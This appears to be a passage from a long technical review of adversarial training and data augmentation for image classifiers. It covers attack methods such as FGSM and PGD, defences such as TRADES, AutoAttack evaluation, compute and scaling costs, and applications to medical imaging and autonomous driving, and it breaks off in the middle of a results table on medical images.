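# Adversarial Training and Data Augmentation in Healthcare and Autonomous Driving: How the Defences Scale and What Survives Deployment

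## How the two defences work and what scaling them means

Neural networks that process images can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from ones they handle correctly. The difference may come from a new hospital scanner, rain on a car's camera, or a person who altered the image on purpose. Adversarial training and data augmentation are two common ways to prepare a model for such differences. Adversarial training attacks the model during training and uses the resulting inputs as training examples. Data augmentation adds altered or synthetic copies of the training examples (rotated, noisier, foggier) without searching for the copy that causes the largest error.

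An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave to a photograph. They did this by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), which is the largest change an attacker may make. For images, the budget usually applies to each pixel value separately, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy under a stated attack within a stated budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy is very sensitive to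 how the evaluator configures the attack.

### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and δ the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches for the δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation updates the weights as in ordinary training, but on the attacked images. After each update the old perturbations are out of date, so the attack has to run again. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*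 (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same objective for medical images and changes only the loss to suit the task.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, approximates it in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which each pixel would raise the loss, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

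$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection Π reduces any pixel change that exceeds the budget to the maximum allowed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical recipe of ten steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Each training iteration then takes about nine times as much compute as a normal one.

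PGD could stop at a poor local maximum and miss a much more damaging perturbation. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar loss values, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) against the strongest attacks they tried. These results support the networks' robustness but don't prove it, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

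### Why random noise does not replace an attack

Data augmentation replaces the maximum with an average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \big[ L(\theta, t(x), y) \big]$$

The designer chooses T, a set of transformations with a probability for each. Each training step draws one at random, applies it to the image and updates the weights as usual. This adds little computation because it needs no search. The designer must know the task, however, because the label must still be correct after the transformation. Mirroring a photo of a cat doesn't change what it shows, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

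Random noise does not cover the attacks, however much is used, and a linear classifier shows why. Suppose the input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and decides by whether the total is above or below zero. Let every weight have size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let the budget be 4/255, or about 0.0157.

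An attacker who knows the signs of the weights moves each input in the direction that raises the score. Each input adds only 0.0000157, but together the 150,528 inputs raise the score by about 2.36. If a coin toss chose each direction instead, the contributions would be the same size but would mostly cancel. Their sum would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. To match the attack, random noise would have to land about 388 standard deviations from its mean, a figure equal to the square root of the number of inputs. The gap widens with resolution because, at the same weight size, doubling the number of inputs doubles the attacker's shift but multiplies the typical noise shift by only about 1.4.

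In training, a noisy copy therefore gets almost the same score as the clean one and does little to change the model's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on digit classifiers with a budget ε of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. FGSM produced an error rate of 89.4% on an undefended network, and adversarial training cut that to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size gave little or no protection, with error rates of 86.2% for noise of exactly plus or minus ε and 90.4% for noise spread evenly between those values. The 17.9% overstates how well adversarial training works, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

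The arithmetic above is exact for a linear classifier but only a guide for a deep one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a clean image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of a trained network, which contradicts the assumption that the network is roughly linear over that distance. The control experiment is therefore better evidence for deep networks.

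None of this makes augmentation the inferior method. Common corruptions are degradations that no attacker designed, such as fog, blur, noise or compression. They are not chosen using the model's weights, so the worst case within a perturbation budget may never occur, and training against it can waste effort. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined robustness to adversarial perturbations and to random noise separately. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) describes the probability that a prediction survives a random perturbation as less conservative than the worst case and potentially more relevant in operation. However, a model can score well on average across fog densities and still fail every time at one of them.

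Some methods compromise between the two. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to withstand most perturbations in the budget rather than all of them. It reports a better balance with considerably less computation than adversarial training, on digits and small photographs. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, is a separate problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats it apart from small perturbations, and reports gains in medical imaging for distribution shift, not for adversarial examples.

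### The price in clean accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right but which lie so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push them across.

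Their toy example shows that natural accuracy and robustness can conflict. It divides a line into strips of width ε and gives neighbouring strips opposite labels. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but every point is within reach of a strip with the other label, so an attacker can always defeat it. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its error. The example is contrived because the attack budget equals the width of the strips, but it shows that the conflict can come from the data and the budget, whatever the training method.

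TRADES, the method they derived from this, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second compares the model's output on the clean image, f(x), with its output on the attacked image, f(x′), and penalises any change. Because the second term never uses the label, unlabelled images can contribute to it. The weight 1/λ sets the exchange rate between the two goals. Zhang and colleagues varied it and measured accuracy (in per cent) on clean images and under PGD:

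| Penalty weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On the photographs, the step from 1 to 5 raised robustness by about six points and lowered clean accuracy by a little over five. On the digits, robustness improved with almost no loss of clean accuracy, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Goodfellow and colleagues even saw adversarial training lower the clean error of a digit classifier, from 0.94% to 0.84%. The trade-off therefore varies by task, and a hospital or carmaker can't infer its own from a benchmark.

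### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient. If the gradient is zero, random or misleading, PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist, and the evaluator records a robust accuracy that is too high. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces this problem, called gradient masking, to three causes in the design of defences: operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

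They then wrote attacks to get round each cause. Some defences clean the image with a non-differentiable filter before classifying it. Because the filter's output is close to its input, the attacker runs the filter normally on the forward pass but computes the gradient as if it returned the image unchanged. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Attacks fitted to a particular defence are called adaptive. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD was not among the seven and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

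Masking also happens by accident. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found these zero gradients in classifiers for voting ballots and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. A very confident two-class diagnosis model could plausibly have the same fault.

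Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs that are easy to check. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and a black-box attack, which has no access to the model's internals, should not beat a white-box attack, which does. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed. A larger perturbation budget should let more attacks succeed, and an unlimited one should let every attack succeed. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows that such checks can distinguish two similar defences, both of which compress and reconstruct the image before classification. One did well against attacks that used its own gradients but collapsed under black-box and approximate-gradient attacks, while the other, which produced more realistic reconstructions, did only slightly worse under them.

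### What AutoAttack adds

Many evaluators used PGD with a badly chosen step size, or used nothing else. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack so that nobody has to tune anything. It consists of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
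- Auto-PGD aimed at specific wrong classes, with a loss built from ratios of score differences. Rescaling the model's scores leaves this loss unchanged, so extreme confidence no longer hides the gradient.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without randomised components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than ten points in 13 cases. One model, whose original paper had reported 31.4%, scored 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the targeted one. The standard adversarially trained models lost much less accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to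 44.04%, and the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%.

According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. But Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and its four fixed attacks cannot adapt to a new defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the older advice that evaluators should also use adaptive attacks and confirm that their attacks have converged. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work that found masking in TRADES, a form of adversarial training, under some training settings. The same review finds no single procedure that covers fixed models, randomised models, models with several kinds of input and AI agents. For many of the systems that hospitals and cars run, someone has to build a strong attack before the robust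 accuracy can be trusted.

### Four senses of scaling

Scaling a defence can mean four different things, and success in one says little about the others.

Scaling these defences can mean using larger models and datasets. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to this relationship on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs with ten possible labels. Their best model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the curves flatten near 90%. They estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their labels. These results don't establish whether CT scans or road scenes follow similar curves.

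Scaling a defence can mean covering more kinds of attack and corruption. Training against one perturbation budget protects mainly against that budget, and Athalye and colleagues noted that training on per-pixel limits gives only limited robustness when the distance measure changes. *Auto-ART* summarises a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Average robustness across the attacks had improved, but in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing. The worst case is the relevant measure when an attacker can choose among the nine attacks.

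Scaling can mean covering more modalities, or kinds of input. A budget of 4/255 has no direct meaning for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points, because an attacker can shift, add or delete points. In text, the smallest possible change is a different character or word. Dong and colleagues point out that even within medicine, MRI, CT, X-ray and ultrasound differ in their intensity distributions and channels. The min-max objective therefore needs a separate definition of a small change for each new modality.

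Finally, scaling can mean moving from a tested model to a working system. The model then receives images from a scanner or camera after some processing, and its output goes to a doctor or a braking controller. Any of these stages may weaken an attack or introduce a failure that the model's test did not cover.

### How a clinic and a vehicle differ

Clinics are short of data, which Dong and colleagues attribute to privacy, the rarity of some conditions and the cost of acquiring images. They add that the datasets are often imbalanced, which raises the risk of overfitting. A vehicle fleet can record far more data than anyone could label, but dangerous moments are rare in it.

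The two fields differ just as much in the time available to check a model's output. A scan can usually wait for a second reading, and a radiologist looking at an imperceptibly perturbed image still sees the true anatomy, even without noticing the tampering. This helps only if someone reads the image independently. A car has to respond within a fraction of a second, often without a second check.

The likely attackers also differ. In medicine, Dong and colleagues name insurance fraud as one danger in their survey. A fraudster may have legitimate access to the digital file and plenty of time to alter it. They also describe diagnosis systems as complex and unlikely to receive updates, so a weakness may go unfixed for a long time. Someone who wants to mislead a passing car will rarely have access to its camera feed, so a physical attack, such as a sticker on a road sign, is easier. That attack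 has to work on a moving camera, at varying distances and in varying light.

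## What adversarial training costs as models and datasets grow

Adversarial training adds computation every time a hospital or carmaker trains a model, because the attack has to run again on every batch of images. Robust models also need more training data than ordinary ones, and making the model larger helps little unless the dataset grows too. Researchers have measured these effects almost entirely on photographs.

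### Counting the passes in one training step

An ordinary training step consists of a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because every layer needs two gradients, one for its weights and one for its input. The whole step therefore takes about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone.

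An attack step leaves the weights alone and needs only the gradient for the image. Its backward pass therefore costs about 1 unit, and the attack step about 2. Bartoldson and colleagues count a training step with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss like this:

| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps at 2 units each | 20 |
| Forward pass on the clean image, which the attack uses as its reference | 1 |
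| Forward passes on the clean and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both, for the weights | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Dividing 27 by 3 gives the factor of nine. The same count works for any number of attack steps K:

$$\text{cost relative to an ordinary step} = \frac{2K+7}{3}$$

The simpler method of Mądry and colleagues trains only on the attacked images. With K attack steps, each training step takes (2K+3)/3 times the compute of an ordinary one, or about 7.7 times when K is 10.

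For example, a model that needs 100 GPU-hours of ordinary training would need about 900 with TRADES and ten attack steps. On a machine with eight GPUs, training would take nearly five days instead of half a day. A team that retrains four times a year would use 3,600 GPU-hours instead of 400, or 18,000 if it also tries five values of the TRADES penalty weight each time. These figures assume the same model, data and number of training steps, but robust training usually needs a larger model, more data and more steps.

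### Scaling laws for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. To fit one for adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The images came from generators of varying quality. The measure of quality was FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and equals zero when they match. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of images and q for the FID, their formula is equivalent to:

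$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that only better images can lower. It is 0.48 for perfect synthetic images, 0.56 for the best generator tested (an FID of 1.65) and 0.74 for one with an FID of 14.26. The formula fitted poorly with the worst generator included, but a more complicated formula led to similar conclusions.

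Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes a model about 18 times larger, and halving the second takes about 20 times more images. Training compute grows with the product of model size and dataset size, so halving both terms takes more than 360 times as much compute and leaves the floor unchanged.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert loss into accuracy. A loss of 0.48 converts to about 90%, which is the predicted plateau if the synthetic images are perfect. The lowest loss achievable with their best real generator converts to only about 84%.

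One study estimates that an adversarially trained classifier of tiny photographs would need roughly 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP) to match human performance, even with unlimited perfect data. That would take 25,000 high-end GPUs about 3,000 years. The study's best model took a little over 10^21 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude and could easily be far off. But even if it were a thousand times too high, training would still occupy those GPUs for three years.

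The scaling laws were more useful at realistic compute budgets, where they implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A 79-million-parameter model trained on more images with the same compute reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point higher. The best model, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. The laws also predict that halving the model's size from the optimum adds only about 10% to the training compute, if the dataset grows to compensate. A carmaker could find that trade attractive, since it trains a model once but runs it in every vehicle.

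These were the best CIFAR-10 results in 2024, but such results are soon out of date. The public ranking is on RobustBench, whose maintainers accept stronger attacks as well as new models, so a model's listed accuracy can also fall after publication.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

Bartoldson and colleagues' best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label those 2,629 images. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this estimate.

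A direct count gives a lower figure. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

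Removing the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so part of the apparent gap to human performance comes from the benchmark. This result relies on only three labellers, all from the team, and on images from attacks on one model. The same fault can affect training. In one example, the ten-step training attack changed a horse into something people might take for a dog, but the label remained "horse".

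### Why robustness needs so much data

*Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training* (2025) repeats an older theoretical result that robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem that shows how large the difference can be. Each input has many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule determines the label from the large features, but the sign of the tiny feature also gives the label.

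An ordinary classifier can always be right by using the tiny feature. But an attacker can set that feature to zero with a very small change, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule that links combinations of large features to labels. Because the rule is arbitrary, knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict the label of another. The classifier must therefore see most combinations during training, and their number doubles with each added feature, from about a million with twenty features to about a billion with thirty.

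Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10. Of the 3,072 directions in which the images vary, they removed the 512 with the most variance, which left about 2% of the total. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still reached about 85% accuracy. Much of the useful information is therefore so faint that a small perturbation can overwrite it.

They then varied the amount of CIFAR-10 training data while keeping the compute constant. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a mathematical guarantee rules out any successful attack within the budget. Extra compute without extra data helped much less. Their networks were designed so that the output can never change by more than the input does, and were not adversarially trained, so the five-point gain may not apply to PGD training.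 However, the importance of data agrees with the scaling laws above.

Ordinary training on huge datasets improves robustness much less. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the success rate of attacks by only about 3.2% on average. The attacks were black-box, such as masks, corruptions and style changes, which are weaker than PGD with full access to the model.

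### Adversarial training at ImageNet scale

ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, usually processed at 224 by 224 pixels, against 32 by 32 for CIFAR-10. Early attempts at adversarial training on it took a lot of computation. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) used 30 attack steps and 64 or 128 GPUs. By the count above, each training step took 21 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Standard adversarial training with a budget of 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 20 to 25%, depending on the network.

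*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvXL, a two-stage method that reduces the computation needed for adversarial training. The long first stage saves computation by shrinking images to 112 by 112 pixels and attacking them with a single PGD step. The models are vision transformers, which process images in patches, so halving the height and width leaves a quarter of the patches and about a quarter of the computation. The short second stage uses full-size images and three PGD steps.

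In tests on a small model, training on full-size images throughout gave 54.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and the two-stage version gave 52.5% with a quarter of the compute. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was 39.3%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled that stage's compute and made no difference to the final robustness. Shrinking the images also worked better than randomly hiding three quarters of their patches, which used the same compute and gave 46.5%.

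The larger datasets come from the web and have captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues used an existing text encoder, without training it further, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. They then trained the image model so that an attacked image still produced numbers close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

With these savings, they could vary model size and dataset size separately. The table gives some of their results, with compute relative to the first row and accuracies in percent. The attack is 20-step PGD.

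| Model | Training data | Compute | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | ImageNet-1K | 1 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-1K | 3.4 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-1K | 11 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | plus ImageNet-21K (13 million images) | 3.4 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | the same, trained for longer | 6.8 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | the same, trained for longer | 16 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
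| ViT-H | plus DataComp-1B (1.3 billion images) | 77 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On ImageNet-1K, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute and added 0.2 points of robustness, compared with 2.2 points on the larger ImageNet-21K. Training ViT-L on more varied images added 1.4 points with no extra compute. Clean accuracy rose along with robustness, so at this scale more data and larger models can partly offset the trade-off between them.

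Wang and colleagues' largest model has about a billion parameters and processed 5.12 billion training samples. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255, against 59.6% for the previous best model. Training took about 12 times the compute of that earlier model, and they estimate that it would have taken about 250 times without their compute savings. The model also scored about 13 points higher than earlier ones against attacks that measure the perturbation differently from the training attack. The 71.0% isn't comparable to the 73.71% on CIFAR-10, because the CIFAR-10 test allowed twice the budget and had ten classes instead of 1,000.

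### Synthetic images in place of real ones

Few organisations own a billion suitable images, so synthetic ones are an obvious substitute. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one model on synthetic images alone, and it reached 71.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, above the previous record.

ImageNet proved harder, and Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts with synthetic data had brought limited improvement there. As they scaled up the data and the models, the loss oscillated during training. This led to adversarial overfitting, in which a model becomes robust on its training images but not equally robust on new ones. They introduced strategies to limit the problem and reached 71.54% on ImageNet-1K under AutoAttack. That is half a point above AdvXL, which is too small a difference to rank the methods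 unless the budget and test images were identical. More usefully, the result shows that synthetic data can support robustness at this level, although adding images does not help if training becomes unstable.

Synthetic images don't provide robustness by themselves. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that models trained on synthetic images were significantly more vulnerable to adversarial examples than models trained on real ones. The gap was widest for models that learned from labels. Those models had ordinary training, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues attacked every synthetic image during training. The attacks probably made the difference, though the two studies also used different images and networks.

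### One-step training and how it fails

The simplest way to reduce compute is to replace the ten PGD steps with a single FGSM step. Without TRADES, this lowers the compute per training step from about 7.7 times that of an ordinary step to about 1.7 times. The illustrative 100-hour model would then take about 170 GPU-hours instead of 770.

Training with FGSM can cause catastrophic overfitting, which *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) describes as very high accuracy against FGSM on the training images together with almost zero accuracy against PGD on the test images. A model can lower its training loss by distorting its loss surface so that FGSM's single step lands on a harmless perturbation. Damaging perturbations remain nearby, and an attack that takes several smaller steps finds them. This is gradient masking, caused here by the training method itself.

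*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows how suddenly FGSM training can fail. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training with a budget of 4/255 gave 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 12/255, it gave 0.00%, as did a common variant that starts from a random point, while two newer one-step methods kept 30.17% and 32.13%. The failed FGSM model had the highest clean accuracy of the four, 80.23%, so a team that checked only clean and FGSM accuracy would have picked a model with no robustness to AutoAttack at this budget.

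Researchers disagree about the cause. *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training* attributes the failure to overfitting on the adversarial examples used in training. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) attributes it to an imbalance between the inner optimisation, which strengthens the attack, and the outer one, which updates the weights. The collapse is easy to detect by running PGD on held-out images throughout training. AdvXL also used one-step attacks for most of its training, but its small budget of 4/255 and final stage of three-step attacks probably helped it avoid the problem.

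### Fine-tuning with little data

A team with a few thousand images can't train a robust model from scratch, but it can adapt one that someone else trained on a large dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) benchmarks this approach on 40 pretrained models with between 5 million and 90 million parameters. It adapts each model to six small datasets with ten-step attacks at 4/255, then measures accuracy on clean images, on common corruptions and under three kinds of AutoAttack.

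The benchmark compared three ways to adapt a model, and updating all the weights for 50 passes through the data worked best. Its best total score was 61% higher than the best from five passes and 53% higher than the best from training only the final layer. The highest-scoring model was a convolutional network that had non-robust pretraining on a large version of ImageNet and was then trained on the new task with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over all datasets and tests.

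Robust pretraining, in which the original model is itself adversarially trained, helped most when the adaptation used little compute. Robustly pretrained models took the top three places both with five passes over the data and when only the final layer was trained. With 50 full passes, the best of them came ninth. A team with only enough compute for a brief adaptation should therefore look for a robust starting model, while one with more compute may do better with an ordinary model pretrained on more data.

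Larger models generally scored better, but the gain depended on the pretraining. From medium size (25 to 30 million parameters) to large (80 to 90 million), scores rose by 43% with ordinary supervised pretraining but only 12% with robust pretraining. According to the benchmark, robust models gained less because they already scored high at medium size. The 12% is a rough figure because only five of the 40 models had robust pretraining, but a small gain fits the ImageNet-1K rows in the table above, where a bigger model added little until the data grew as well.

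In the benchmark, model rankings from training only the final layer predicted the rankings from full fine-tuning fairly well, especially with TRADES. A team could save compute by screening many candidates that way and running the 50 passes only on the best few.

### What carries over to scans and roads

None of these experiments used CT scans, X-rays or driving scenes. The fine-tuning benchmark came closest, with five sets of ordinary photographs and one of satellite images. Any conclusions about healthcare or driving are therefore inferences, which are stronger for some findings than for others.

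The factor of nine should carry over well, because it depends on the number of passes through the network, not the number of pixels. But each pass takes more compute, because a CT scan with 300 slices of 512 by 512 pixels contains about 79 million values, over 500 times as many as a 224-by-224 colour photograph. Memory may be the first limit. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* notes that current implementations of TRADES have to store two forward passes at once. If a GPU barely has enough memory to run a 3D model on one scan, the team would have to cut the scan into blocks, and the worst perturbations for the separate blocks may not combine into the worst one for the whole scan.

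AdvXL's main compute saving comes from a long first stage on low-resolution images, and it is less likely to transfer to medical scans and driving. A dog is still recognisable in a photograph at half resolution, but a small lesion or distant pedestrian that was four pixels wide shrinks to two. The first stage would then teach the model little about the smallest objects, and the short second stage would have to make up for it. Researchers could test this by measuring robust accuracy separately for small and large lesions, or for near and distant pedestrians.

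The shortage of labels may be easier to overcome. Hospital archives often hold a written report for each scan, and these reports could be used as web captions were in AdvXL. For vehicle fleets, the TRADES penalty could be applied to unlabelled footage. In both cases the extra data would mostly show common situations. If a hazard appears in one of every 100,000 driving clips, a million clips contain about ten examples of it. Doubling the dataset would add only about ten more, and average robust accuracy could improve even if accuracy on that hazard did not. Accuracy on a class that makes up 0.1% of the test images can fall from 100% to zero while lowering overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

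Synthetic data could hide the same gap. A generator learns from existing images, so it has little basis for drawing a rare tumour or an overturned lorry that rarely appears in them. FID would probably not reveal the omission, because it compares statistics over the whole set of images, which barely change with something present in one image per thousand. Under the scaling law, the dataset would then count as high quality even though the cases that matter most were missing. A generated scan may also be labelled with a disease but show no sign of it, and a radiologist has to spend time checking for that.

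Attacks can make labels wrong in a similar way. If a lesion is 6/255 brighter than the tissue around it, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase it. Training would then force the model to report a lesion in an image that no longer shows one. On CIFAR-10, about 7% of the test images no longer matched their labels after attacks at that budget. The share could be higher for faint findings on medical scans, so a team would need to base the budget on the contrast of the faintest sign the model has to detect.

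## Adversarial training on medical images

By 2021, experiments on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI had shown that imperceptible changes to an image could mislead cancer classifiers most of the time. Adding PGD-perturbed images to the training data recovered some of the lost accuracy, but less against stronger attacks. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), which covered five kinds of medical image, adversarially trained models did worse than standard models on clean images but, on most tasks, much better on degraded ones.

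### Robust and nonrobust features

A feature here is a pattern that a model has learned to associate with a class. It is robust if it still indicates the right class after the worst perturbation within the budget, and nonrobust if that perturbation makes it indicate a different class. The outline of a kidney on a CT slice is probably robust. A faint regularity in the pixel values, which would look like noise to a radiologist, may be nonrobust even if it predicts the diagnosis well.

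Mouton and colleagues first asked whether a model could diagnose from nonrobust features alone. They used five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, abdominal CT slices and breast ultrasound. They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and used one type of convolutional network, WRN-16-8. For each task they took these steps:

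1. Train a network on the original images.
2. For each training image that the network gets right, pick a class at random and run 100 steps of PGD, within a budget of 4/255, to make the network predict that class.
3. Label the altered image with the random class.
4. Train a new network on the altered images and test it on unaltered ones with their true labels.

To a specialist, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. For example, an image of a kidney may be labelled "liver". Only the nonrobust features match the labels, so any accuracy above chance on the real test images must come from those features.

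The new networks beat chance on all five tasks. Their balanced accuracy was 59.24% on the tissue slides of PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy of each class so that a common class can't dominate the result.

To study robust features, Mouton and colleagues trained other networks with TRADES, using a penalty weight of 5 and ten PGD steps, with perturbations limited to 4/255. TRADES discourages a network from using nonrobust features but may not remove them all. Because this training took about ten times the compute of ordinary training, they tried fewer training settings for some of the robust models, as few as 12 instead of 32.

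### What the robust models lost and gained

The table shows balanced accuracy, in per cent, for the two tasks with the largest losses on clean images. The corrupted images come from MedMNIST-C, which adds artificial blur, noise, compression and similar degradations to the test sets.

| Test images | Tissue slides, ordinary training | Tissue slides, adversarial training | Retinal scans, ordinary training | Retinal scans, adversarial training |
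|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.55 | 76.08 | 82.90 | 72.60 |
| Corrupted | 24.89 | 45.78 | 27.72 | 60.90 |
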